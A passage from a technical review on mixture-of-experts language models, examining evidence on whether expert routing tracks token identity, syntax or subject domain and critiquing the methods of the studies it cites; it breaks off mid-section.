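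At that context length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the attention memory of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, although it has more active parameters. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning performance is about three to six months behind the best closed models. As with expert routing, this evidence shows that a model can perform well under the constraint, but it does not measure the constraint's effect on performance.

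Unlike expert sparsity, sparse attention selects which earlier tokens to read, and every token still passes through the same attention weights. It doesn't divide the model's parameters into parts that different inputs use, so engineers have no separate set of weights that they might remove to delete the model's knowledge of a subject.

Some recent Alibaba models also store parameters in n-gram embeddings, which are tables of learned vectors for short runs of tokens. The model looks up only the entries that match the current text. Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in December 2026, has 20.5 billion parameters in these tables and 35 billion in the main model, according to Faisal (2026), *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*. The main model also routes each token to 8 of 256 experts and uses sparse attention (TrustList, *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, 2026, for the attention). We can't tell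 from its scores how much each of these three forms of sparsity helps or hurts.

Expert routing is the best-tested way to leave most of a model's processing weights unused on each token, but it is not the only sparsity constraint compatible with strong performance.

### Why performance does not reveal specialization

A sparse model can benefit from extra parameters under many divisions of work among its experts, including ones that ignore meaning. Its success therefore doesn't show that the experts have divided knowledge by subject.

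Hash routing is the simplest example. The developer fixes a rule that assigns each token in the vocabulary to certain experts, instead of training a router. Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token to the expert given by the remainder when its vocabulary number is divided by 4. If "cell" is number 1,001, it always goes to expert 1, whether the text is about biology or prisons. The expert can still treat the two uses differently, because the hidden state it receives includes context. But any routing preference expert 1 shows for biology is only because biology texts use "cell" so often.

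Roller and colleagues introduced hash routing in 2021 and found that it performed about as well as the learned routers of the time. DeepSeek now uses it in the first three layers of V4, where V3 had ordinary feed-forward networks, and uses learned routing in the rest. V4's overall scores show that a strong model can have some expert layers whose routing doesn't depend on context. But the scores don't isolate the effect of those three layers, so they can't show that hash routing would work throughout such a large model.

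Models with similar scores may also divide the work among their experts very differently. After training on 1 trillion tokens, the full EMO model scored 42.8% on MMLU and 12.0% on GSM8K, compared with 42.4% and 13.9% for its standard counterpart. EMO's developers report that its experts group by subject, whereas the standard model's experts respond more to features such as punctuation and prepositions. A division that makes sense to people doesn't always improve performance, however. In Falke and colleagues' multilingual tests, reserving experts by language for every token gave worse predictions than learned routing.

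Li, Xuyang and colleagues suggest that experts may specialize most when about 20% of parameters are active, which would help explain why that share worked best. They did not test this, and they note that researchers had not yet observed clear specialization even in the best mixture-of-experts models.

Li, Ma and colleagues found that selecting experts at random in one layer of a trained model can greatly reduce its performance, especially if the model has no shared experts. This shows that the experts have adapted to the tokens they usually receive, but not that the router assigns tokens by subject. Scrambling the hash in a model trained with hash routing could have the same effect, even though its original routing never depended on the subject.

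## Evidence that routing follows token identity and syntax

Under hash routing, each token goes to the same experts regardless of context. Researchers who examined learned routers between 2021 and 2024 found that many behaved similarly: experts seemed to specialize in particular words, punctuation marks or parts of speech rather than topics. Tests on newer models confirm that the token still strongly influences routing, but context also changes which experts the router selects, especially after the first layers.

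### First looks inside trained routers

Lewis and colleagues examined a BASE model that routes each token to one of 128 experts in a single layer halfway through the network. For 21 of the experts, they listed the input tokens most often routed to each. One list was "year", "years", "billion", "million" and "tonnes". Another was "his", "'s", "its", "their" and "our", and a third consisted of single letters. They suggest that the tokens in each group tend to have similar continuations, and conclude that routing depends mainly on superficial signals.

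The 21 experts listed in BASE Layers were selected for display, however, and the paper notes that many others depended on longer context, which was harder to show. The lists therefore prove that token-based experts exist, but not that most experts are token-based. Balancing load over only a few sequences can't explain these experts, because BASE layers shuffle tokens from many sequences before balancing.

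In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) inspected routing by hand in a model whose encoder and decoder each had six expert layers with 32 experts. In the encoder, some experts mostly processed punctuation, others verbs, proper names, numbers, or articles and conjunctions. Every encoder layer also had at least one expert for sentinel tokens, the placeholders that mark missing pieces of text. They selected these experts as examples, and many others had no clear specialty.

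The decoder showed no such pattern. Zoph and colleagues measured the entropy of routing for sentinel tokens, which would be about 3.5 if the router spread them evenly over all 32 experts. It was 3.4 in every decoder layer. In the encoder it ranged from 1.2 to 2.2, which is as concentrated as an even spread over three to nine experts. They suspect the training task caused the difference. The decoder's text consisted only of the missing pieces and their sentinels, so a higher proportion of its tokens were sentinels. The router also handled decoder tokens in groups of 456, compared with 2,048 in the encoder. Each group therefore covered a narrower range of meanings, which may have left the experts less to specialize in.

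In the multilingual version, encoder experts again grouped tokens by function. For example, one expert processed both English "for" and French "pour". Experts in this version did not specialize by language.

### Mixtral and OpenMoE

To test whether Mixtral's experts specialize by subject, Jiang and colleagues counted how often the router selected each expert in the first, middle and last layers on different parts of the Pile. The router selected the eight experts in very similar proportions for ArXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The proportions differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems.

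Routing was more regular for individual tokens. The word "self" in Python code and "Question" in English often went through the same expert, and indentation in code always did, particularly in the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues note that hidden states in those layers are closely related to the model's input and output tokens. This evidence comes from a few highlighted passages, not a systematic count.

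"Mixtral of Experts" reports how often two consecutive tokens had the same top expert. The rate was 14–15% in the first layer, 24–28% in the middle layer and 20–26% in the last, compared with 12.5% expected from random routing. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words, so a rule based only on the current token would not obviously produce this rise. It may reflect context that neighbouring tokens share.

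*OpenMoE* (2024) goes furthest in attributing routing to token identity. It plots the routing of models with 32 experts per layer and concludes that the router simply follows the token's ID in the vocabulary, which it calls "context-independent specialization". The token "ed", for instance, went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". One expert's most frequent tokens included "has", "have" and "had", and another's included "can", "will" and "would".

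By contrast, the router used most experts about equally across text sources and programming languages. Expert 21 received slightly more code and mathematics, but the tokens most often routed to it included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both. Routing differed more between natural languages. The router sent more simplified and traditional Chinese to experts 5 and 16, and more Japanese and Korean to expert 14. The tokenizer usually gives different languages different tokens, so routing by token would also separate languages.

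These preferences formed early. The developers compared saved checkpoints and found that the routing of "ed" and "an" stayed almost the same, even after they changed the training objective and cut the share of code from 52% to 20%. They infer that once an expert has learned to process a token, sending that token elsewhere raises the loss, so training pushes the router back to its earlier choice.

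OpenMoE reports the same token-based routing in DeepSeekMoE but not in Mixtral. Citing a social media post, it suggests that Mistral AI built Mixtral by upcycling, which means copying the feed-forward networks of a trained dense model to create the experts. The experts would then have started nearly identical, and the hidden states would already have carried meaning when the router began to learn. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also consider upcycling a likely reason for Mixtral's weak specialization. Neither team tested this explanation, but if it is correct, Mixtral is poor evidence about models trained from scratch.

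Specialization may also depend on the unit of routing. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) found that experts can develop a weak specialization by topic when the router makes one choice for a whole sequence. Such a router sends every token in the sequence to the same experts, so it can't separate nouns from punctuation.

### Predicting parts of speech from the routing path

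These early studies relied mostly on examples and plots. In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) tested the link with syntax more systematically. They ran 5,000 English sentences (about 116,000 tokens) through six models and recorded each token's routing path, meaning the experts selected for it at every layer. For Mixtral, this path contains 64 choices, two in each of 32 layers. They then trained a small neural network on two-thirds of the tokens to predict a token's part of speech from its path alone, and tested it on the rest.

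The table also shows how concentrated routing was within a layer. For each part of speech, Antoine and colleagues calculated the combined share of the k experts that processed the most of its tokens, where k is the number of experts the model selects per token. The figures are averages over layers and 13 parts of speech.

| Model | Experts selected | Accuracy from path | Share of top k experts | Share under even use |
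|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 89% | 48% | 12.5% |
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 86% | 52% | 25% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 84% | 50% | 25% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 82% | 39% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 80% | 44% | 9.4% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 75% | 49% | 12.5% |

Punctuation was the most concentrated category shown for Phi-3.5-MoE. In one layer, two of the 16 experts processed 85% of it. Comparing such shares with those expected under even use somewhat overstates specialization, because an expert that receives many tokens of all kinds can rank among the top k for many parts of speech.

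The accuracy figures show that routing paths contain a lot of information about part of speech, but not that routers respond to syntax. Always guessing a word's most common part of speech gives 91% accuracy, which is higher than any path achieved. A path that only identified the word would therefore be enough to produce these results. Antoine and colleagues also split the data by token, so the same word could appear in both the training and test sets.

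A stronger test keeps the token the same and changes its grammatical role. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) did this with 500 colons in three syntactic roles. The colons in each role followed a visibly different route through the layers, although the experts at any single layer showed little structure. Token identity can't explain this difference, though the test covered only one punctuation mark.

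### The same word in different contexts

Antoine and colleagues also made predictions from routing paths with some layers removed. In three of the six models, removing the early layers reduced accuracy more than removing the late ones, which suggests that information about the token is concentrated near the start of the network.

The structure of a transformer explains why. The first layer starts from an embedding, a vector that depends only on the token, and attention then adds information from the surrounding text. As a simplification, write the hidden state as a token part, e, plus a context part, c. The router is linear, so its scores are

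r = We + Wc

Suppose the token part of the router score for "apple" favors expert 1 over expert 2 by 0.5. In the first layer, a programming context shifts the difference by only 0.1 towards expert 2, so expert 1 still ranks higher. In a later layer, where attention has added more context, the shift is 0.8, so expert 2 leads by 0.3 and the word goes to a different expert in a program than in a recipe.

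Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick observed this pattern in gpt-oss-20b. They placed "apple" in everyday text and in coding text, and compared the experts selected at each layer. The first layer used largely the same experts in both contexts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. The test covered only one word and one sentence, so it shows that context can change a token's routing but not how often it does.

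The result contradicts OpenMoE's claim of context-independent routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick believe OpenMoE was undertrained, but did not test this. OpenMoE was weak, scoring about 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, but across its checkpoints, routing showed no sign of becoming less dependent on token identity as training went on.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports a similar example from a research model with 1,024 experts per layer. The token "bank" shared 14–33% of its experts between "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" across three routing steps. The comparison lacks a baseline, so the overlap might be just as low between two sentences about river banks.

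Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) provided such a baseline in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, with the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. "Carry", for example, means one thing with camping gear and another with sound over water. They asked each model to define the word in context and recorded which experts the router selected when the word appeared at the start of the answer. The six models included DeepSeek-R1, two Mixtral models and two of Meta's Llama 4 models.

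To compare models with different numbers of experts, they corrected the overlap for chance. If a layer selects k of N experts and two occurrences of a word share o of them, the score is

(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

The overlap score is 0 when two sets of selected experts overlap as much as expected from random selection, and 1 when the sets are identical. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 routed experts, so two random selections share an average of 8²/256 = 0.25 experts. If two occurrences share six experts, the score is (6 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25) = 0.74.

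In all six models, overlap was significantly higher when the word kept its sense, with the largest differences in the middle layers. But the average difference in the score was at most about 0.06, which for DeepSeek-R1 would be about half an expert out of eight. Even when the sense changed, the word's two occurrences shared far more experts than chance would predict. Meaning affected routing, but the word itself accounted for more of the overlap. Sentences that use a word in the same sense may also have more similar subjects, so the difference may not come from word sense alone.

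Olson and colleagues also kept the sentence fixed and replaced one word. In a sentence about a "glorious" show, for example, "splendid" preserves the meaning and "notable" changes it. On average over the test set, replacements that preserved the meaning changed the selected experts less than those that did not. This is weaker evidence of routing by context, because words with similar meanings often have similar embeddings, so a router that responded only to the token could produce the same result.

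### Whether vocabulary explains domain patterns

An expert can appear to prefer a domain only because it prefers tokens that are common there, as OpenMoE's expert 21 suggests. *OLMoE* measures both vocabulary and domain preferences.

Zhou and colleagues found that samples from one domain share many more of their most important neurons than samples from different domains. To test whether vocabulary alone caused this pattern, they repeated the analysis using only tokens that appeared in every sample. The samples covered chat, mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. If vocabulary were the only cause, the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap should have almost disappeared.

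Across the six models, 74–91% of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained. The gap shrank most in OLMoE, from 51 to 37 percentage points. In Qwen3.6, a 2026 model, it fell only from 47 to 43 points. Overlap between domains rose in every model, so common vocabulary accounts for some of what domains share.

The test is limited because only 6 to 11 distinct tokens appeared in every sample, and they made up 9–16% of the text. Such tokens can also have different grammatical roles in different domains, as a comma does in a list of program arguments and in an English sentence, so some of the remaining difference may be syntactic. In addition, Zhou and colleagues measured neurons inside the experts, weighted by the router, rather than expert selection alone. Still, the result makes it unlikely that domain patterns in these models are only a by-product of vocabulary.

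### How much the token determines in recent models

Newer work supports the early finding that token identity strongly influences routing, but not the claim that context hardly matters. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) measured how well the token alone predicts which experts a router selects. They built a table of the experts each token was most often routed to, then added the previous token as a second input. For comparison, they trained a classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a small set of active features.

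The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted selections that were correct with the share of actual selections that were predicted. A perfect score is 1. Both models select an eighth of their experts, so predicting that every expert is always active would score about 2 × 0.125 / 1.125 = 0.22.

| Information used | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
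| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Features of the hidden state | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The current token predicted routing fairly well in OLMoE but little better than the trivial prediction in gpt-oss-20b. Depth does not explain the difference, because context usually matters more in later layers and the OLMoE layer was nearer the end of its network than the gpt-oss-20b layer. Part of the gap between the first and last rows may come from comparing a frequency table with a trained classifier. Even so, the low score for gpt-oss-20b suggests that its router does not mainly follow the token.

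In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a network to recover tokens from expert selections, and it recovered 91% of the tokens in 32-token sequences. But a routing path can identify a word even if the word does not determine the path. Suppose "apple" takes one path in recipes and another in programs, and no other word takes either. Both paths then identify the word, but we can't predict the path from the word alone.

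Weak domain patterns are not evidence for token-based routing either. Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral paper's analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. A few experts strongly preferred GitHub or ArXiv, but most received tokens from each source at or below that source's share of the whole collection. Yet the current token predicted this model's routing poorly.

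## Evidence that routing follows subject domain

Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b show only weak preferences for particular sources of text, but some experts in OLMoE and DeepSeek-R1 clearly favour certain domains. Two papers from the same conference in July 2026 disagree about how common such experts are. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models rely on a small core of routed experts whatever the subject. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) concludes that all ten models tested contain experts for particular domains. The two teams examined different tokens and defined a domain expert differently, which explains much of the disagreement.

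### OLMoE compared with Mixtral

*OLMoE* defines an expert's domain specialization as the share of a domain's tokens routed to it, and its vocabulary specialization as the share of a single vocabulary token's occurrences routed to it. If the router sends 65 of 100 occurrences of "Christ" to an expert, that expert's vocabulary specialization for "Christ" is 65%. The token can be the one the model is processing or the one it is about to predict.

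In OLMoE's first layer, one expert received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. An even split would give each expert 12.5%. Many other experts received well above or below that share on specific domains such as arXiv and code from GitHub. Tokens from C4, a broad collection of web pages, were distributed much more evenly. In Mixtral, every expert received close to the even share of 25% in all the domains and layers examined.

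Each arXiv token goes to seven experts besides the arXiv expert, and the measure does not show how much non-arXiv text the arXiv expert processes. Scientific terms alone can't explain why nearly 100% of arXiv tokens reach this expert, because papers consist largely of ordinary words. Either the expert also receives those words when they appear in other domains, or the first attention step already adds enough context to mark the text as scientific.

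Vocabulary explains more of the pattern in the middle of the network. Tokens from GitHub and arXiv often go to the same experts there, including one that favours measurement terms such as "GHz". An expert that favours family words such as "brother" and "daughter" is among the three most used for books. OLMoE's developers conclude that domain and vocabulary specialization are closely linked. Mixtral's experts were less specialized by both domain and vocabulary.

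Mixtral's experts may look less specialized partly because there are fewer of them. Suppose four small experts receive 3.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 times their even share of arXiv tokens. A single large expert that did the work of all four would receive (3.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 4 = 1.0 times its even share, so the preference would disappear from the statistics. Falke and colleagues found that models with smaller experts had higher routing purity, which fits this explanation. But gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and lacks visible domain preferences, so having more experts does not guarantee them. Lasy and colleagues point out that the experts' real domains could differ from the Pile's division into sources.

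OLMoE also suggests that upcycling may be the reason for Mixtral's weak specialization. The paper tests how upcycling affects performance by turning a dense model with 1 billion parameters, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a model with eight experts and training it on another 610 billion tokens. An equivalent model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and pulled ahead at around 600 billion. This is consistent with copied experts limiting what a model can learn, but the paper does not compare the two models' routing.

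Training from scratch may help because routing settles early. After 1% of OLMoE's training, up to about 60% of the experts selected for a token were the ones the finished model selects, compared with 12.5% by chance. After 40% of training, the overlap was about 80%. Experts trained from scratch therefore do most of their learning on the kinds of tokens they will eventually handle, whereas upcycled experts have already learned from every kind of text before the router is added.

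A comparison of two released models can't separate the effect of upcycling from the effects of expert count, data and balancing. DeepSeek's comparison of two 16-billion-parameter models suggests that balancing can matter by itself.

### How the cutoff changes the result for DeepSeek-R1

*PreMoE* ranks the 256 routed experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1 separately for mathematics, science and code, using 200 to 800 sample questions per domain and the model's own reasoning about them. An expert scores on a token only if it is among the router's top eight and its probability within that group is at least the average probability of the top-ranked expert in that layer. The ranking therefore favors experts that are a confident first choice, and it can differ greatly from a ranking by how often each expert is in the top eight. On code, one expert was in the top eight for 42,802 tokens but never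 ranked first, and it came 63rd by frequency and 252nd by *PreMoE*'s score. Another was in the top eight for only 8,382 tokens but ranked first on 59% of them, and it came last by frequency and 51st by *PreMoE*'s score.

The table shows how many top-ranked experts two domains share. The last column corrects for chance as Olson and colleagues' overlap score does.

| Experts compared | Shared between domains | Expected by chance | Corrected overlap |
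|---|---|---|---|
| Top 128 | 80–86% | 50% | 0.60–0.72 |
| Top 16 | 28–42% | 6% | 0.23–0.38 |
| Top 2 | 4–16% | 0.8% | 0.03–0.15 |

The same expert rankings can support opposite conclusions, depending on how many of the top-ranked experts are compared. DeepSeek-R1 appears to use mostly the same experts for mathematics, science and code when the top 128 are compared, but different experts for each domain when only the top 2 are. This contrast remains after correcting for chance, so the most important experts do differ more between domains than the rest.

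The top-2 figure is the least certain, because a tiny change in the scores can swap the second- and third-ranked experts. Even two samples of mathematics questions might have different top-two experts. The scoring rule also sharpens the contrast between domains. When *PreMoE* instead counted how often the router selected each expert, the maps of expert use looked diffuse and differed little between domains.

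### A core of experts for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues sorted MMLU's 57 subjects into nine groups, such as mathematics, biology and medicine, humanities, and business and law. For each group, they averaged the router's weights in every layer and listed the k experts with the highest averages, where k is the number the model selects per token. They compared the lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of experts on both lists by the number on either:

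J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of eight experts that share seven contain nine distinct experts in total, so their Jaccard similarity is J = 7/9 = 0.78. The mean J across subjects was about 0.87 in all three models, equivalent to sharing 7.4 experts out of eight. Random lists in OLMoE would have a J of about 0.07.

They then looked for a core of experts, which they call a "standing committee". Candidates had to be on the list for more than 80% of the groups, or at least eight of the nine. They kept the candidates that no other candidate beat on both average rank and consistency of rank across groups.

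| Model | Experts selected | Mean overlap | Lowest overlap | Core size per layer | Core's share of routing weight | Layers where the core exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1–3 | 15–44% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1–4 | 20–71% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 1–5 | 14–67% | 5 of 48 |

Wang, Xu and colleagues describe the core as consistently receiving most of the routing weight, but it did so in only 15 of the 90 layers. Still, a single expert with 15% of the weight in OLMoE has more than nine times the share it would have under an even split. A core also formed among the routed experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, even though that model has two shared experts, which the analysis leaves out.

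### Reading only the last token

The main analysis records routing only at the last token of each prompt. A standard MMLU prompt gives a question and four lettered options, then ends with a cue such as "Answer:" that is the same for every subject. If the study used this format, the router was processing the same token, at the same stage of the same task, in all nine groups. The next token is also always A, B, C or D, which matters because OLMoE's later layers route more by the token the model is about to predict than by the one it is processing.

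Two subjects could have high expert overlap at the last token even if they share few experts at other tokens. Suppose biology and law prompts each have 100 tokens, and their overlap is 0.87 at the last token but averages 0.30 over the other 99. The average over all 100 tokens is then 0.31.

Other results in the paper suggest that routing at the last token is unusual. Only about 12–20% of OLMoE's experts were in use at that token in a typical layer. The figure would be 12.5% if every prompt in all nine groups had selected the same eight experts. Mouzouni's measurements showed that OLMoE uses its experts almost evenly on ordinary text, so routing can't be this concentrated at most positions. The 0.87 therefore does not describe how the model processes whole questions.

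Wang, Xu and colleagues also analysed 1,000 samples of web text from C4 to check that the core did not depend on multiple-choice questions. They reported results for 14 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where a core of one to four experts received 12–66% of the routing weight. A core can therefore form without an answer cue. However, the team sorted the samples' ten languages into four groups, such as European and Asian, so the test does not show whether different subjects share a core. If the analysis again used the last token, many samples may also have ended with similar punctuation.

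In those 14 layers, the MMLU cores have 32 members in total, and eight of them also belong to the C4 core of the same layer. Chance would produce about one match. Some experts therefore seem to serve very different kinds of text, but three-quarters of the MMLU core members are not in the core for web text.

The only evidence from other token positions is a case study of OLMoE and Qwen3. Words such as "Which", "Suppose", "the" and "in" often went to the same core experts in at least three subject groups, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues infer that the core experts handle reasoning and syntax and the outer experts handle subject knowledge. But a router that responded mainly to token identity would also send "the" to the same experts in every subject. The case study does not measure how much weight the core receives over a whole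 prompt, so neither it nor the C4 test rules out the answer format as the main cause of the high overlap.

The core also changes with k, the number of experts selected. When Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the search in OLMoE with k = 6 instead of 8, 39% of the original core remained. At k = 4, 17% remained, and at k = 12 or 16, less than 30% did.

To test whether the core matters, they suppressed it in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and rescaled the other experts' weights:

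| Layer with suppressed core | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The model clearly depends on these experts to answer such questions. With the core of layer 26 suppressed, only about 5% of the answers it gave were correct, whereas guessing among four options would get 25% right. Because this is below chance, the damage seems to be more than a simple loss of knowledge. Suppression must have disrupted how the model produces an answer, as one would expect if the core handles the answer format. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this with suppressing random experts or equally busy experts outside the core.

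The choice of tokens also affects which experts *PreMoE* ranks highest. When it ranked DeepSeek-R1's experts using only the questions and kept the top half, the reduced model averaged 65.6% on six benchmarks. Ranking them on the model's reasoning as well raised the average to 76.5%.

### Steering models towards domain experts

Do and colleagues define a domain expert by the importance of the tokens it processes. They estimate how strongly each token in a question affects the model's loss and label the most influential tokens "domain-specific". They found that labelling between 15% and 50% of tokens worked well. Each expert then receives a score:

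g = P(expert | domain) × [P(specific | expert) − P(common | expert)]

The first factor is how often the expert is used in the domain. The bracket is the fraction of the expert's tokens that are domain-specific minus the fraction that are common. An expert that processes 20% of mathematics tokens, of which 60% are domain-specific and 40% are common, scores 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04.

Under this definition, the K highest-scoring experts are domain experts, so some experts always qualify, even if their specialization is weak. The score also does not compare mathematics with other subjects, so an expert that processes the important tokens of every subject could count as a domain expert for all of them.

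The score can also misrank experts when the label covers few tokens. Suppose 15% of tokens are domain-specific. An expert that processes 20% of all mathematics tokens, of which 30% are domain-specific (twice the usual fraction), scores 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.08. An expert that processes 1% of tokens, with no preference for domain-specific ones, scores 0.01 × (0.15 − 0.85) = −0.007 and ranks higher.

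The main evidence comes from steering, which multiplies the chosen experts' router weights by a constant. Do and colleagues tripled the weight of the highest-scoring expert in each of ten models, ranging from 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. They tested them on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. All ten models improved, by 3% to 45%.

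They then steered four models with larger sets of experts, about 1% of each model's total. The MMLU-Pro figures below are average accuracies over mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry, and the GPQA Diamond figures cover only the three sciences. They chose the experts using only MMLU-Pro questions, so GPQA Diamond tests whether the benefit carries over to new questions.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, original | MMLU-Pro, steered | GPQA Diamond, original | GPQA Diamond, steered |
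|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 81.7% | 83.3% | 64.4% | 69.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.8% | 84.4% | 65.6% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 69.6% | 51.9% | 56.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.4% | 67.1% | 52.5% | 79.5% |

These gains show that changing a few router weights can improve a model's answers. Do and colleagues report no comparison with random experts or with experts chosen for another subject, so the gains do not show that the chosen experts specialize in a subject. Athmaram, Rao and Ma included a random control when they raised the scores of experts linked to religious words, so their evidence for a topic-specific effect is stronger.

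The largest gain on MMLU-Pro, in chemistry, probably had little to do with subject expertise. Steering raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 50.2% to 79.2%, but fine-tuning raised it to 79.8%, and RICE, an earlier method that boosts experts linked to reasoning in general, raised it to 78.0%. These similar results suggest that all three methods corrected a general problem with how the model reached or gave its answers. On one AIME competition problem, the unsteered gpt-oss-20b got stuck trying more than 20 numerical guesses, while the steered model found the answer.

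Tests of different steering settings also count against the claim. On biology, gpt-oss-20b scored 76.4% without steering and 78.7% when Do and colleagues multiplied the weights of 20 experts by 5. Multiplying the weights by 0.1, which should weaken those experts, gave 77.0%, the same as multiplying by 10. Steering only the five or ten highest-scoring experts lowered accuracy to about 73%. If the score identified biology experts, boosting the highest-scoring ones should help and weakening them should hurt. The best result in these tests is also the figure reported for the main comparison, so the gain partly reflects choosing settings on the test questions.

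### Whether a core and domain experts can coexist

A model can have both a common core of experts and more specialized outer experts, but at the last token of an MMLU prompt, an overlap of 0.87 leaves less than one of the eight places on each list for experts that differ between subjects. If outer experts handle subject knowledge, they must do so mostly at other positions, such as the technical terms in the question.

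Load balancing also limits how often a core of experts can be used. If three of OLMoE's experts processed every token, they would receive three of every eight selections, or 37.5%, compared with 4.7% under even use. The model's nearly even routing rules this out. An expert common to all subjects must therefore handle only certain kinds of token in each subject, such as articles or answer cues, while other experts can still favour the terms or contexts of particular subjects. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that balancing losses hold back a natural tendency to form a core, but they did not train models to test this.

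This division would fit DeepSeek-R1's expert rankings, in which different domains share most of the experts on a long list but few of the highest-ranked ones. It also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that each expert serves several domains but receives more tokens from the domains whose important neurons it disproportionately contains. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes experts that resemble domain specialists mostly in the middle and later layers, so averages over a whole network can hide them.

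The evidence that routing depends on domain is strongest where domains also differ in format. arXiv papers and GitHub code have distinctive symbols and layouts, whereas MMLU questions have the same format in every subject. Comparing routing for biology and history text in the same format, at every token position, would separate the effect of subject from that of format.

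## What a single expert computes

Routing statistics show which tokens an expert receives, but not what it does with them. In 2026, four teams reached conclusions about this that seem to conflict. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick trace routing to the geometry of hidden states and doubt that people can easily interpret it. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes experts that perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues find that each expert handles several unrelated topics. Zhou and colleagues find domain specialization in sets of neurons that span multiple experts.

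Most of these findings are compatible because some concern the router's input, while others concern an expert's strongest outputs, the full range of tokens it processes, or the neurons inside it. The disagreement is over whether a short label can describe an expert, and a direct comparison of labelling methods suggests that it usually can't.

### Similar hidden states get similar scores

The router multiplies each hidden state by a matrix, so it can't give very different scores to two nearly identical hidden states. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick express this as a bound. If W is the router's matrix and hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of two tokens, then

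‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The left-hand side is the distance between the two tokens' lists of router scores. On the right, Π keeps a vector's component in a chosen number of main directions, and I − Π keeps the remainder. The main directions are those in which the hidden states of a text sample are largest. ‖WΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector in these directions. The bound follows from splitting hᵢ − hⱼ into the two parts, since the length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths.

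Suppose the stretch factor is 2, two tokens' hidden states differ by 0.1 in the main directions, and the remainder adds 0.01. The score lists are then at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21 apart, and the gap between any two experts' scores changes by at most √2 × 0.21 ≈ 0.30 from one token to the other. If every expert selected for one token scores more than 0.30 above every unselected expert, both tokens go to the same experts. If two experts are nearly tied for the last selected place, a tiny difference between the hidden states can swap them.

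Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick measured how similar tokens' hidden states and router scores were in the middle layer of five models, using all pairs of tokens from 16 sequences of web text. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar router scores, but pairs with different hidden states sometimes did too. Different hidden states can produce similar scores because a router discards most of what distinguishes them. OLMoE's router, for example, turns 2,048 numbers into 64 scores. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but these results support only sufficiency.

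The same pattern appeared in whole texts. Among 100 sequences of web text and 100 of mathematics, those with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. Hidden states differed more between the two sources than within either one, which would explain why texts from different domains tend to use different experts.

The bound is not evidence against domain specialization, because it would hold even for a router that separated biology from history perfectly. It suggests looking for the source of specialization in what the hidden states represent rather than in the router. It also gives no reason to expect everything an expert processes to share a theme, because the router can send quite different hidden states to the same expert.

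### The same problem can use different experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested how closely routing follows a text's content. They ran 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models and recorded which experts processed each solution. For each solution, they listed the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections, then compared the sets with the Jaccard index.

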